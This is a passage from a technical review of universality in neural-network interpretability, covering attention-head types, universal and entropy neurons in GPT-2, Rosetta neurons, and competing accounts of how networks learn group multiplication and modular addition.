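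The original result also holds for the measure it used, the token-loss difference. By that measure, removing induction heads did more harm than removing function-vector heads in models above 345 million parameters, though the gap narrowed as models grew. Olsson and colleagues said explicitly that they measured loss, not few-shot learning. So induction heads still look important for predicting long texts, but probably not for learning a task from examples in large models.

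Yin and Steinhardt conclude that their results challenge strong versions of universality, because the importance of the two types of head changes with scale. This is fair as a claim about the heads' roles, but induction scores were fairly similar across model sizes, so the heads do recur. A researcher who learned their role in a small model would still be wrong about their role in a large one.

The number of induction heads researchers find also depends on when in training they look. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads had high induction scores early in training that later declined, while no induction head changed in the other direction. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction may be a stepping stone to the more complex function-vector mechanism. Researchers who tested only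 the finished model would miss heads that had been induction heads earlier in training.

### A growing list of named types

Researchers have named many other kinds of head. Duplicate-token heads detect that the current token has appeared before. Successor heads promote the next item in a sequence, such as "17" after "16". *Copy Suppression* describes a head in GPT-2 small that lowers the logit of a token if earlier layers predict it and it has already appeared in the text. This rule explains an unusually large share of the head's impact, 76.9%.

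The list is still growing, and function-vector heads may not be a single type either. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) divides those in three Pythia models into "writers" and suppressive "cancellers". *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) describes heads that help a model learn from examples to add 1 to every sum. These heads work rather like induction heads but pass on the "+1" operation instead of a token, and they don't overlap with the function-vector heads. Similar experiments on three other models suggested that the mechanism recurs.

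Many of these names come from particular tasks, which can make a head seem more specialized than it is. Earlier researchers identified a head in Haiku 3.5 that helps select the answer to multiple-choice questions. When Luger and colleagues looked at the ordinary text that activated it most, they found no multiple-choice questions. The head seems to attend to whatever earlier content is about to become relevant. They suspect it has a single general function, but they could not describe that function precisely enough to test it. A list of short, definite names would therefore probably omit the head or describe it wrongly.

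### Inspecting every head in GPT-2 small

The best attempt to go through a whole model without choosing a head type first comes from Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the combined output of all the heads in each layer of GPT-2 small. Each feature direction *i* then consists of 12 pieces, $d_{i,1}$ to $d_{i,12}$, one for each head. The share of the feature that belongs to head *k* is roughly

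$$h_{i,k} = \frac{\lVert d_{i,k}\rVert}{\sum_{j}\lVert d_{i,j}\rVert}.$$

For each of the 144 heads, Kissane and colleagues inspected the ten features with the highest share. The person who did this mostly did not know beforehand which heads earlier studies had described. All ten features were closely related in only 14 heads, just under 10%. The researchers estimate that the other 90% do at least two different jobs.

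They tested this on one head without using the autoencoder. The head's features suggested that it both copied digits from earlier in the text and completed web addresses. When they ablated each head in its layer in turn, removing this one hurt performance the most on both tasks.

Their list of notable heads allows a rough count of how many fit the best-known types:

| Type | Clear examples in GPT-2 small | Share of 144 heads |
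|---|---|---|
| Induction | 4 | 2.8% |
| Duplicate-token | 2 | 1.4% |
| Previous-token | 1 | 0.7% |
| Successor | 1 | 0.7% |
| Total | 8 | 5.6% |

Including three doubtful cases, which Kissane and colleagues describe as weak or non-standard, would bring the total to 7.6%. The list is selective, so these figures are minimums. Only four of the eight clear examples are among the 14 heads that seemed to have a single role. So for about 3% of the model's heads, one of these four types seems to describe everything the head does.

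Other ways of counting give higher figures. *HydraHead* (2026) reports that the circuit Wang and colleagues found for completing sentences about Mary and John contains 26 heads in seven classes, or 18% of the model's heads, but those classes describe roles in only one kind of sentence. A low count might also matter less if the unnamed heads did little. *HydraHead* cites Voita and colleagues, who identified three specialized types of head and found they could remove most of the others with negligible loss of quality. That is a reasonable argument for caring less about the rest, though heads that are dispensable on average may still matter for rare tasks.

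Kissane and colleagues' method probably understates how many jobs heads have. Ten features is a small sample, and a head's minor jobs may not appear in it. The method also favours features that come mainly from one head, so it misses work that several heads share. It could also overstate the number of jobs, because a person may fail to see what ten features have in common. The search for features had no fixed target, but a person still had to recognise that the features belonged together.

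The inspection did find a difference that targeted searches had missed. GPT-2 small has two induction heads in its sixth layer, which had seemed redundant, but the features suggested that one of them responds mainly when at least two tokens in a row match earlier text. On random sequences, that head's induction score rose from below 0.3 to above 0.7 once the match was that long, while the other head already scored 0.7 with a single matching token. The original test repeats a whole sequence, so nearly every match is long and the two heads are hard to tell apart.

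Wang and colleagues had found that the induction heads in the circuit for names pass on some signal about the position of the repeated name, but could not identify it. Kissane and colleagues also used the features to identify this signal. They found features that depended on whether the name had come before or after "and". When they changed the names and moved them around but kept this relation the same, 93% of the effect remained. Changing only "and" to "alongside" left 43%.

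The researchers found three families of features in all the models they studied: induction, short-range context (such as being inside a question) and the general subject of the text. So induction heads are not just an artifact of the test used to find them. But the researchers chose these families as illustrations and did not match individual features across models.

Even the share of features that involve induction depends on the method. In a small two-layer model, 586 features came mainly from one induction head, about 5% of the features that were ever active. Kissane and colleagues checked these 586 automatically and found that 450 behaved like induction for particular tokens, such as predicting "board" after a word that "board" had followed earlier in the text. Luger and colleagues point out that autoencoders of this type tend to split a behaviour like copying into many features that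 might be better understood as one. If so, the 5% figure overstates induction's share of the model's distinct behaviours.

### Sorting heads automatically

Some newer studies sort heads into groups instead of labelling them one by one. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026) does this for two models of protein sequences, ESM-3 and ESM-C. It describes each head by a list of measurements and groups similar heads using *k*-means, a standard clustering method. Three groups fitted ESM-3 best. For ESM-C, one measure slightly favoured two, but the researchers kept three because two groups would have merged heads that favour particular amino acids with heads that attend to fixed positions. The choice is sensible, but it makes the two models look more alike, and the researchers made it partly because they could recognize the groups.

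*DeAR* (2026) sorts attention heads in a model of images and text, and relies on recognition at an earlier stage. It first gives each head a list of phrases describing what the head responds to, then clusters the phrases without fixing the number of clusters. This identifies heads for colour, shape, texture and location. Although the clustering is unsupervised, a head whose role is hard to describe in words cannot get an accurate label.

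It is better to group the heads first and compare the groups with known types afterwards. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) does this for a shortlist of 20 heads in each of 17 models. It groups heads whose attention profiles are correlated, then checks the largest groups against templates for repetition and novelty fixed in advance. Where a group matched a template, the heads in the group and the heads fitting the template overlapped by about 74% on average, but the two sets were identical in only four of the 17 models for each template. The known types therefore correspond to real groups, but their boundaries are inexact. Because the analysis covers only 20 heads per model, it does not estimate how many of the other heads recur.

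## Neuron families in GPT-2, matched first and named afterwards

In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) matched neurons across separately trained models by a general rule, without specifying what any neuron might respond to, and only then tried to name the ones that matched. The earlier study with Wes Gurnee as first author had instead looked for 100 features listed in advance. Matching without a list removed the most obvious source of the streetlight effect. But the researchers still relied on what they could recognize when they sorted the matched neurons into families, so the study's count of shared neurons is less exposed to the effect than its account of what those neurons do.

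### Correlating every neuron with every other

GPT-2 medium has 24 layers of 4,096 neurons, or 98,304 in all. Gurnee and colleagues compared five models of this design, labelled *a* to *e*, which differed only in their random seeds. They deliberately chose conditions that favour universality. Models that also differ in data or design would presumably have less in common, so the result is a rough upper bound for them.

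They ran the models on 100 million tokens from the Pile, a large public collection of text. For each neuron *i* in model *a* and each neuron *j* in another model *m*, they calculated the correlation $\rho_{i,j}$ between the two neurons' activations. Each of the four comparisons covered nearly 10 billion pairs.

With so many candidates, a neuron's best match will have a noticeable correlation even if the two neurons don't really correspond. As a baseline, the researchers replaced the neurons in each layer of model *m* with random mixtures of those neurons, which roughly amounts to rotating the layer's space of activations. The mixtures carry much the same information, but none of them is a neuron. If neuron *i* correlates as well with the best mixture as with the best real neuron, there is nothing special about the match. The excess correlation is the difference, averaged over the four other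 models:

$$\varrho_i = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{m\in\{b,c,d,e\}}\Big(\max_j \rho_{i,j}^{a,m} - \max_j \bar\rho_{i,j}^{a,m}\Big)$$

Here $\bar\rho$ is the correlation with a mixture. Gurnee and colleagues called a neuron universal if its excess correlation was above 0.5. If a neuron's best matches have an average correlation of 0.8 and the baseline is 0.2, the excess is 0.6 and the neuron counts as universal. With a baseline of 0.35, the excess is only 0.45 and the neuron doesn't count, although its matches are just as good. The baseline might be that high if a feature affected so much of the layer that even random mixtures correlated with it.

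### A few percent of neurons

In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 neurons counted as universal. The paper reports this as 1.23%, but the count gives 1.27%. The share was 1.26% in Pythia-160M, a smaller model from another family, and 4.16% in GPT-2 small. The matches were fairly consistent across models. For universal neurons in GPT-2 medium, the best correlation was on average only 0.105 higher in the most similar model than in the least similar one.

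It is unclear why GPT-2 small has so many universal neurons. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that larger models may have a smaller share of them. The score itself could also contribute. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) found that correcting a different measure, one that compares whole representations, for chance can remove or even reverse a trend with model size. This is because the chance level of a maximum over layers rises as the representations use more dimensions. The excess correlation also subtracts a maximum, so something similar might happen here. But size can't be the full explanation, because Pythia-160M has exactly as many neurons as GPT-2 small and a share of universal neurons like that of GPT-2 medium. Pythia-160M also had different training data and a somewhat different design.

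The threshold matters even more. Gurnee and colleagues say there is no principled place to put it, and a later study shows how much depends on the choice. Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, repeated the analysis on five GPT-2 small models at three points in training:

| Point in training | Universal at a threshold of 0.4 | At 0.5 | At 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 steps | 9.58% | 4.74% | 2.00% |
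| 200,000 steps | 10.99% | 5.56% | 2.35% |
| 300,000 steps | 11.33% | 5.71% | 2.41% |

Moving the threshold by a tenth roughly doubles or halves the share. At a threshold of 0.5, the shares are slightly higher than the original 4.16%, possibly because Nandan and colleagues used only 5 million tokens and compared two models at a time instead of averaging over four. Their models came from the same public collection as the originals, so they replicated the analysis but not the training.

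They also found that over 80% of universal neurons were still universal at the next checkpoint. When they set the outputs of the universal neurons to zero, the model's predictions changed a lot. If these neurons have such a large effect, counting them understates how much of the computation is shared. But they report that removing all the non-universal neurons had a minimal effect. Taken literally, this would mean the model hardly needs about 95% of its neurons, which is difficult to believe. The result would make more sense if they had removed only a control group of similar size.

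### Naming the matched neurons

After inspecting many universal neurons by hand, Gurnee and colleagues wrote several hundred automated tests. Each test gives every token a yes-or-no label, such as whether it contains a digit or is a plural. The labels came from properties of the vocabulary and from spaCy, a program that tags grammar. If *v* is the neuron's activation, *y* is the label and *β* is the share of tokens labelled "yes", the neuron's score on the test is

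$$1 - \frac{(1-\beta)\,\sigma^2(v\mid y=0)+\beta\,\sigma^2(v\mid y=1)}{\sigma^2(v)}.$$

This is the share of the variation in the neuron's activation that the label explains. It is 1 if the label fully determines the activation and 0 if the label explains none of the variation.

The researchers named some families by what activates the neurons and others by what the neurons do to the rest of the model, which they read from the weights:

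| Family | Example | How the researchers identified it |
|---|---|---|
| Unigram | Active on one word or piece of a word, such as "an" | Vocabulary tests |
| Alphabet | Active on a single letter, and less strongly on tokens that begin with it | Vocabulary tests |
| Previous-token | Active if the token before contained a comma | Vocabulary tests with the labels shifted by one |
| Position | Active at certain distances from the start of the text | A procedure from an earlier study |
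| Syntax | Active on negation | Grammar labels |
| Semantic | Active on places in Canada | Source of the text, and topics labelled by hand |
| Prediction | Makes years between 1700 and 2050 more likely as the next token | Weights |
| Suppression | Makes tokens with an opening bracket less likely | Weights |
| Partition | Favours tokens that begin with a space over those that don't | Weights |
| Attention-deactivation | Makes a head attend to the start-of-text marker, which nearly switches the head off | Weights |
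| Entropy | Makes the model less confident in its prediction | Weights |

The previous-token family shows how much the results depended on the tests. Gurnee and colleagues happened to find one neuron that seemed to respond only to the token before the current one. They then reran their tests with every label shifted by one token and found many more such neurons, mostly in layers 4 to 6. The first tests missed these neurons because no label fit them. A neuron that tracks a less obvious relation between tokens could score low on every test in both rounds.

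Features of meaning were the hardest to test for, because no program can label every token by topic. The researchers relied on the sources of the texts and a set of hand-labelled topics, but say this leaves "many interpretable neurons undiscovered and uncategorized". The list of families therefore partly reflects which properties are easy to label automatically.

The number of neurons also overstates the number of distinct features. Gurnee and colleagues found 105 neurons that respond to the start-of-text marker, and often found several that respond to the same word. Few of these neurons had nearly identical weights, so some apparent duplicates may differ in what else they respond to.

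### From universal to interpretable

Gurnee and colleagues expected universal neurons to be easier to interpret than others, and concluded that they often are. A proper test would compare the share of universal neurons that nobody could name with the same share in a random sample of other neurons. The paper doesn't report how many of the 1,253 universal neurons fit a family, and the researchers did not inspect the other 97,051 neurons in the same way.

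They did calculate some statistics for all the neurons. Universal neurons are usually inactive but occasionally very active, while the activations of the others are closer to a bell curve. A neuron that fires rarely and strongly is easier to name, because a person can look at the few tokens that activate it and ask what they have in common. This is harder when a neuron's activation varies throughout a text, because no small set of tokens stands out. So the difference in interpretability may be real, but some of it could arise because the usual method, examining the tokens that activate a neuron most, suits universal neurons better.

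Rare, strong firing also affects what a match means, because correlation gives extreme values a lot of weight. Imagine two neurons that both have an activation of 10 on the same token in every thousand. On the other 99.9% of tokens, their activations are unrelated and vary around zero with a standard deviation of 0.1. Their correlation is still 0.91, so they would easily count as a match. The lack of agreement on most tokens may not matter if the weak activations are just noise, but the blind test of a curve detector in InceptionV1 showed that weak activations can be hard to interpret.

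At the other extreme, Gurnee and colleagues noticed a group of neurons with low excess correlations. These neurons are mostly in the first quarter of the network, are active on a large proportion of tokens, and have input and output weights that point in almost opposite directions. The researchers listed this among the results they did not fully understand.

### Entropy neurons

Gurnee and colleagues found entropy neurons without looking for any expected meaning. Training penalizes large weights, so they guessed that a neuron with large weights must be doing something useful. Most of these neurons were uninteresting, but a last-layer neuron with the fifteenth-largest weights in GPT-2 medium had the most uniform direct effect on the logits of any neuron in the model. Adding the same amount to every logit changes no probabilities, and a neuron in the last layer can affect only the logits, so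 this one looked useless despite its large weights.

The explanation lies in a step called layer normalization, which rescales the model's final vector to a standard size before the model calculates the logits. The neuron adds to this vector in a direction that has almost no effect on the logits. The vector gets longer, so the rescaling shrinks everything else in it. If *n* is the neuron's contribution, *x* is the rest of the vector and the two are at right angles, the logits shrink by a factor of

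$$\frac{\lVert x\rVert}{\sqrt{\lVert x\rVert^2+\lVert n\rVert^2}}.$$

If *n* is about 1.7 times as long as *x*, the logits halve. A token whose logit was 2 above its only rival's is now 1 above, and its probability falls from 88% to 73%. The ranking of the tokens stays the same, but the probabilities are spread more evenly. Entropy measures this spread, which gives the neuron its name. Gurnee and colleagues also found a neuron in the previous layer that has nearly opposite output weights and makes the model's predictions more confident.

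No list of concepts would have included such a neuron, since it doesn't stand for anything in the text. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports that Katz and Belinkov had already noticed neurons of this kind, but speculated that they added a constant bias. So an unusual pattern in the weights can draw researchers' attention, but they still have to work out what it means.

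Gurnee and colleagues had tested the neurons by forcing their activations to fixed values, and cautioned that this might not show how the model uses them. Stolfo and colleagues tested them on ordinary text. For six entropy neurons in GPT-2 small, much of the effect on the loss came through the rescaling, while for 100 random neurons the rescaling made no significant difference. They also gave the model passages in which 100 tokens occurred twice. Induction heads make the model very confident during the repeat, and one entropy neuron reduced this confidence. When the researchers kept its activation from rising above its earlier average, the entropy of the predictions fell by up to 70%. The neuron seems to work as a hedge, raising the loss a little when the model is right and lowering it a lot when the model is confidently wrong.

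Stolfo and colleagues found entropy neurons in GPT-2, Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and LLaMA2 7B. This is good evidence that the role recurs in several model families, though by then the search had a target, and Gurnee was one of the team. Later studies have complicated the description:

- *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) compares models before and after the training that turns them into assistants. It finds largely the same entropy neurons in both, so these neurons cannot explain why the models' confidence changes. But the selection rule takes the ten neurons with the least varied effect on the logits from among those with large weights, and would therefore find ten in any model.
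- According to *Context Copying Modulation* (2025), the entropy neurons in Llama-3-8B have smaller weights than other neurons. Anyone who had searched that model for the original oddity would have missed them.
- *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) reports that the neurons become inactive in versions of GPT-2 without layer normalization. In the original GPT-2 medium, removing the three strongest lowered entropy by over 3% but changed the loss by only 0.1%. This supports the explanation, and also means that the mechanism depends on a particular design.

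### Rosetta Neurons in image networks

A year earlier, Dravid, Gandelsman and colleagues (2023) had matched units in image networks before naming them. In *Rosetta Neurons*, they compared eight networks that differed in design, training method and task, since some classify images and others generate them. They called the shared units Rosetta neurons after the Rosetta Stone, which carries the same text in three scripts.

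To find these units, the researchers had a generator produce 1,600 images, passed the images through the other networks, and correlated the units' activations across every point of every image. Two units matched if each was among the other's five most correlated units. A generator unit counted as a Rosetta Neuron if it had a match in every other network. The researchers merged near duplicates, which typically left about 50 concepts per dataset, and only then looked at example images to identify each one.

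An earlier method, Network Dissection, compares units with parts of images that people or another program have labelled, so it can find only what is on the list of labels. *Rosetta Neurons* uses no such list. For pictures of tench, a fish that people often hold up for the camera, the shared concepts included a person's head, hand and shirt, but also contours and shading. The researchers could also use the generator to produce new images that activated a chosen unit, which helped them name the concepts. They found that one concept that might have been mistaken for "hat" was the colour red.

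The study leaves the same gap as the work on GPT-2, because it doesn't report what share of all units the 50 concepts cover or how many of the concepts were hard to describe. The matching rule also sets no minimum correlation, so a weak match counts if there is no better one. And the correlations can reflect context rather than content. In one picture of a dog, two matched units were active where the tongue would normally be, although the tongue wasn't visible.

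### Larger models and a fairer comparison

The largest follow-up covers language models with up to 30 billion parameters and image models with up to 5 billion. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, matched models from different families, such as Pythia and OPT, so the models differed in more than their seeds. Each neuron had to be the other's single best match. The number of matches *R* grew with the average number of neurons *N* as a power law,

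$$R = cN^{\alpha},$$

with *α* between about 0.5 and 0.7. An exponent below 1 means that larger models have more shared neurons but a smaller share of them. The language models ranged from about 40,000 neurons to 2 million. If *α* is 0.6, a fiftyfold increase gives roughly ten times as many matches, and the share falls by nearly 80%.

Two controls suggest that the matches are real. Untrained networks produced very few, and when the researchers scrambled the inputs to one model, only 20 to 100 matches remained. DINOv3, a recent image model, was an exception to the trend, with no clear growth in the number of matches as it got larger. Dravid and colleagues suspect that its training method, which constrains the network's representations, changes how features are organized.

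This study also compared matched neurons with unmatched ones, which the work on GPT-2 had not done. The researchers showed GPT-5.4 the 20 images that most strongly activated each neuron and asked whether a single visual feature explained them all. They did this for five sets of 100 matched neurons and five sets of 100 unmatched ones at each model size. GPT-5.4 answered yes more often for matched neurons, and the gap widened in larger models. The instructions allowed for patterns that "may not be easily nameable", which makes the test less biased towards familiar concepts than a list of labels would be.

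It still depends on the judge recognizing the pattern. In a separate check, GPT-5.4 used what it had seen to predict which of ten new images would excite a neuron, and was right 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Whether a neuron has one feature or several can also depend on the wording. As Dravid and colleagues point out, a neuron that responds to cats and dogs has one feature if we describe it as responding to mammals, and two if we describe it by species.

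A case study avoids some of these problems. A language model had labelled one matched and one unmatched neuron in Pythia-6.9B as related to JavaScript, based only on the passages that activated each neuron most. Dravid and colleagues then used each neuron to pick out JavaScript from a collection of code in six programming languages. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the matched neuron scored 0.98 and the unmatched one 0.09, barely better than the 0.06 for a random selection. The unmatched neuron responded to web programming more broadly. This is one pair, but it shows that two neurons can receive the same label when it accurately describes only one of them.

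Other recent work also links universality to interpretability. *Complete or Sparse* (Zhou and Klindt, 2026) studies a simplified setting with exactly as many neurons as underlying variables in the data. It proves that if activations must be non-negative and as small as possible, the best network gives each variable its own neuron. Two such networks would differ only in the order and scale of their neurons, so every neuron would have a single meaning and a match in the other network. The proof doesn't cover superposition, where there are fewer neurons than variables. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) breaks down the representations of 162 image models into dimensions, which can combine many neurons. People found the dimensions that recurred most often the easiest to interpret, while those specific to one model had more to do with low-level visual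 properties. The method was designed to produce interpretable dimensions, so it may miss other shared structure. Still, the link between universality and interpretability has much better support now than it had in 2024.

### Why single-neuron matches favour legible features

The link may partly be a consequence of comparing single neurons. Suppose that two networks both represent a feature, and that in each network one neuron carries it more cleanly than any other. Dravid and colleagues define the isolation *s* of the feature as the part of that neuron's variance that comes from the feature, divided by the part that comes from everything else. If "everything else" is unrelated in the two networks, the correlation between the two neurons is

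$$\rho = \frac{1}{\sqrt{(1+1/s)(1+1/s')}},$$

where $s'$ is the isolation in the second network. When the two are equal, this simplifies to $s/(1+s)$, which is just the feature's share of the neuron's variance. A feature that accounts for 80% of the variance in both neurons gives a correlation of 0.8. One that accounts for 20% gives a correlation of 0.2, and the neurons would fail the threshold of 0.5 even before anyone subtracted a baseline. Both networks have the feature in both cases, but only the neurons that are mostly devoted to it match. Those are also the neurons that a person can describe in a short phrase.

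Dravid and colleagues use the same idea to explain the power law. They assume that the importance of features falls off with their rank *r* as $r^{-\beta}$, with *β* above 1, and that a network has a limited amount of isolation to distribute among features, proportional to its number of neurons. Isolating a feature has diminishing returns, so it is best to give the most important features clean neurons and leave the rest in superposition. The number of features with clean neurons then grows as $N^{1/\beta}$, and values of *β* between about 1.4 and 2 give the exponents they measured. The model is simple and they chose it to fit the trend, but it also predicts that matched neurons become more selective in larger networks, as they did in most of the tests.

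If this account is right, the low share of universal neurons is weak evidence about the share of universal features. Two networks could represent the same features and still have few matching neurons, because each packs the less important features into its neurons differently. Before researchers can compare those features, they have to separate them, which is what sparse autoencoders are for.

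## Networks trained to combine elements of a group

For some small mathematical tasks, researchers can list nearly all the candidate features before training begins, which they can't do for language. The best-studied of these tasks is combining two elements of a group. Chughtai and colleagues' experiments on this task led them to distinguish weak from strong universality. They expected the networks to use a particular algorithm, and their measurements seemed to confirm it. Other researchers then trained networks of the same design and described a different algorithm that fitted most of the same measurements.

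### Clock arithmetic and shuffled cards

A group is a set of elements with a rule for combining any two of them into another element of the set. One element must leave the others unchanged when combined with them, every element must have an inverse that cancels it, and bracketing a longer combination differently must not change the result. For example, the hours on a clock form a group under addition. Three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock, written 10 + 3 = 1 (mod 12).

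The 120 ways to rearrange five cards form another group, S5. Combining two rearrangements means doing one after the other, and the order can matter. Swapping the first two cards and then the second and third gives a different result from making the same swaps in reverse order.

The network receives two elements, *a* and *b*, and has to pick out their combination *ab* from all the elements of the group. Researchers train it on some of the pairs and test it on the rest. The group S5 has only 14,400 pairs, so they can check the network's answer to every possible input.

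### The algorithm researchers expected

To add on a clock, one can turn each number into an angle, add the angles and read off the result. Neel Nanda and other researchers had found signs of this in a network trained on addition modulo 113. It seemed to give each candidate answer *c* a score of

$$\cos\left(\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{n}\right),$$

summed over a few values of *k*. The whole number *k* is a frequency, which sets how far round the circle each step goes. The cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is a whole number of turns, as it always is if *c* equals *a* + *b* (mod *n*). For example, 3 + 4 = 2 (mod 5), and the scores are:

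| Candidate *c* | *k* = 1 | *k* = 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.81 | 0.31 | −0.50 |
| 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.50 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.50 |
| 4 | −0.81 | 0.31 | −0.50 |

Either frequency alone picks out the right answer with a lead of 0.69. Using both increases the lead to 2.5, which explains why a network might learn several frequencies.

Chughtai and colleagues extended this to any finite group by replacing angles with matrices. A representation assigns a matrix *ρ*(*g*) to each element *g* so that multiplying the matrices of two elements gives the matrix of their combination: *ρ*(*a*)*ρ*(*b*) = *ρ*(*ab*). Every representation is built from irreducible ones, which cannot be split into smaller parts. In modular addition, the irreducible representations correspond to the frequencies. S5 has seven, but one is trivial because it assigns the number 1 to every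 element, which leaves six candidates for a network to learn.

In the expected algorithm, the network looks up *ρ*(*a*) and *ρ*(*b*), multiplies them, and scores each candidate by

$$\text{score}(c) = \operatorname{tr}\big[\rho(a)\,\rho(b)\,\rho(c^{-1})\big] = \operatorname{tr}\rho(abc^{-1}).$$

The trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. It is largest for the element that changes nothing, and $abc^{-1}$ is that element when *c* = *ab*. For S5, a 5 × 5 matrix of zeros and ones can represent each rearrangement by marking where each card goes. Its trace is the number of cards that stay in place. Removing a redundant dimension from this representation gives the "standard" representation of S5 and lowers every trace by 1. The simpler "sign" representation assigns +1 to rearrangements made of an even number of swaps and −1 to the others, so it can only narrow the answer to half the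 group.

### One list, different selections

Chughtai and colleagues first analyzed one network trained on S5. Its scores had a correlation of 0.77 with the traces of the standard representation and 0.51 with those of the sign representation. Together they explained 84.8% of the variation in the scores, and the other four representations contributed nothing. The same two representations accounted for almost all of the network's input weights, and 126 of its 128 neurons belonged to one or the other. When the researchers removed the part of the neurons' activity that matched *ρ*(*ab*) in the standard representation, the loss rose from almost zero to 7.55, worse than random guessing. Keeping only the scores the algorithm predicted instead reduced the loss by 70%.

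The evidence was weakest for the multiplication step. In the standard neurons, only 11% of the variation matched *ρ*(*ab*). About 77% matched *ρ*(*a*) or *ρ*(*b*) separately, and 12% matched none of the three. Chughtai and colleagues suggested that the unexplained part was a by-product of multiplying with such simple neurons. This was a reasonable guess, but they had not shown how the neurons did the multiplication.

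They then repeated the main measurements on seven groups: two of modular addition, two of the symmetries of polygons and three of permutations. For each group, they trained both transformers and simpler networks with one layer of neurons, using four seeds each. Every network seemed to use the same algorithm, with representations from its group's list.

However, the networks varied in which representations they used. Among 50 simple networks trained on S5, most used two representations, typically sign and standard, but some used more. The sign representation consistently came first, while the order of the others did not strictly follow their size. Transformers tended to learn fewer representations than the simpler networks, despite having more parameters. Chughtai and colleagues interpreted the shared algorithm as support for weak universality and the variation in representations as evidence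 against strong universality.

### Cosets instead of matrix products

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) used the same set-up for S5 and S6, the groups of rearrangements of five and six cards. They too noticed that the networks' activity was concentrated in a few representations. But when they plotted the input to one neuron, they saw that it took only a few distinct values, which matched the cosets of a subgroup.

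A subgroup is a smaller group inside the larger one, such as the 24 rearrangements in S5 that leave the fifth card in place. Combining each of these with the same rearrangement gives a coset, such as the 24 that move the fifth card to first place.

A neuron can detect whether *ab* belongs to this coset without multiplying any matrices. Suppose that the rearrangement done first moves the fifth card to place *j*, and the second moves whatever card is in place *j'* to first place. The combination moves the fifth card to first place only if *j* = *j'*. In an example from Stander and colleagues, the first input contributes −4, −2, 0, 2 or 4 to the neuron's total as *j* goes from 1 to 5, and the second contributes 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4 as *j'* does. The total is therefore

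$$(2j-6) + (6-2j') = 2(j-j'),$$

which is zero exactly when the two places match. The neuron turns negative totals into zero, so it misses the cases where *j* is smaller than *j'*. A second neuron with the signs reversed catches those. There are 25 pairs of starting and finishing places, and the answers for all of them identify any rearrangement in S5.

This account also explains why the scores resemble traces. If a network scored each candidate *c* by the number of cards that *c* and *ab* send to the same place, the score would be

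$$\#\{\text{cards sent to the same place}\} = \operatorname{tr}\rho_{\text{standard}}(abc^{-1}) + 1.$$

Adding 1 to every score does not change the probabilities, so the scores cannot show whether the network multiplied matrices or counted shared cosets. Concentration on a few representations cannot show this either, because a function that is constant on cosets tends to be concentrated in the same way. Removing those representations would therefore harm the network's performance under either account.

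Stander and colleagues tried every subgroup on each neuron, rather than relying on one they had noticed, and recorded which best explained the neuron's inputs. S5 has 156 subgroups and S6 has 1,455. Over 99% of neurons in 228 networks varied less within the cosets of some subgroup than they did overall, and most hardly varied within them at all.

They also intervened on the networks. Reversing the sign of one input's contribution reduced accuracy to zero, while reversing both left it perfect, as expected if the two contributions cancel. In another test, they made the neurons output the absolute value of a negative total instead of zero, which lets a single neuron detect a mismatch in either direction. The loss fell by a factor of about five million, which the matrix account gave no reason to expect.

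### Both observations were right but incomplete

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, reconciled the two accounts. They found that the neurons use small sets of vectors that the matrices of a representation only rearrange. For the standard representation of S5, the set consists of five evenly spaced vectors, one for each card. A neuron's response to an input depends on where the input sends one of these vectors. The response is therefore built from a single representation, as Chughtai and colleagues reported, and is constant on cosets, as Stander and colleagues reported. Wu and colleagues proved that any function with both properties must have this form.

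Their account also helps explain why networks learn the standard four-dimensional representation of S5 much more often than the other one. The standard representation's smallest set has five vectors, while the other's has ten. A complete circuit needs a neuron for every pair of vectors, so it takes at least 25 neurons for the standard representation and 100 for the other. The smaller a representation's smallest set, the more often networks learn it. The selection still varies by seed, but it is more predictable than it seemed in 2023.

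To test the explanations, Wu and colleagues used a method from *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), which turns an explanation into a guarantee of accuracy. They first built an idealized network that followed the explanation exactly, then calculated how far the real network's scores could differ from its scores. If the idealized network scores the right answer 5 points above any other and the differences can reduce this lead by at most 3, the real network must also be right. The guaranteed accuracy is the share of inputs that pass this test.

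Both accounts were tested on 100 networks trained on S5. The coset account guaranteed no accuracy above 0% for any of them. The new account guaranteed nearly 100% for about half of them and nothing above 0% for most of the rest, and checking a network this way took about a third as long as checking every input. Inspection showed that many of the networks for which the new account failed did not match it, for example because they lacked neurons for some pairs of vectors.

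A guarantee of 0% does not prove the coset account false, because the account doesn't specify all the weights and the calculation had to use the worst case for the rest. But Wu and colleagues also repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network where they knew the coset account could not be true, and the results again seemed to support it. The interventions could have exposed a bad explanation, but passing them was weaker evidence than it appeared.

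Chughtai and colleagues' measurements were therefore sound and compatible with the coset account. Their mistake was to infer that the neurons multiplied matrices. Stander and colleagues found no evidence of matrix multiplication except in the sign representation, where the matrices are single numbers.

### The clock and the pizza

A similar dispute arose over modular addition. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) compared two small transformers trained to add modulo 59, one with ordinary attention and one that gave both inputs a fixed, equal weight. They concluded that the first added angles, which they called the Clock algorithm, and that the second used a different method, which they called Pizza.

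In the Pizza algorithm, the network places both numbers on a circle and takes the midpoint between them. The direction of the midpoint identifies the sum, much as a topping lies in one slice of a pizza. The score is

$$\left|\cos\frac{\pi k(a-b)}{n}\right|\cos\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{n}.$$

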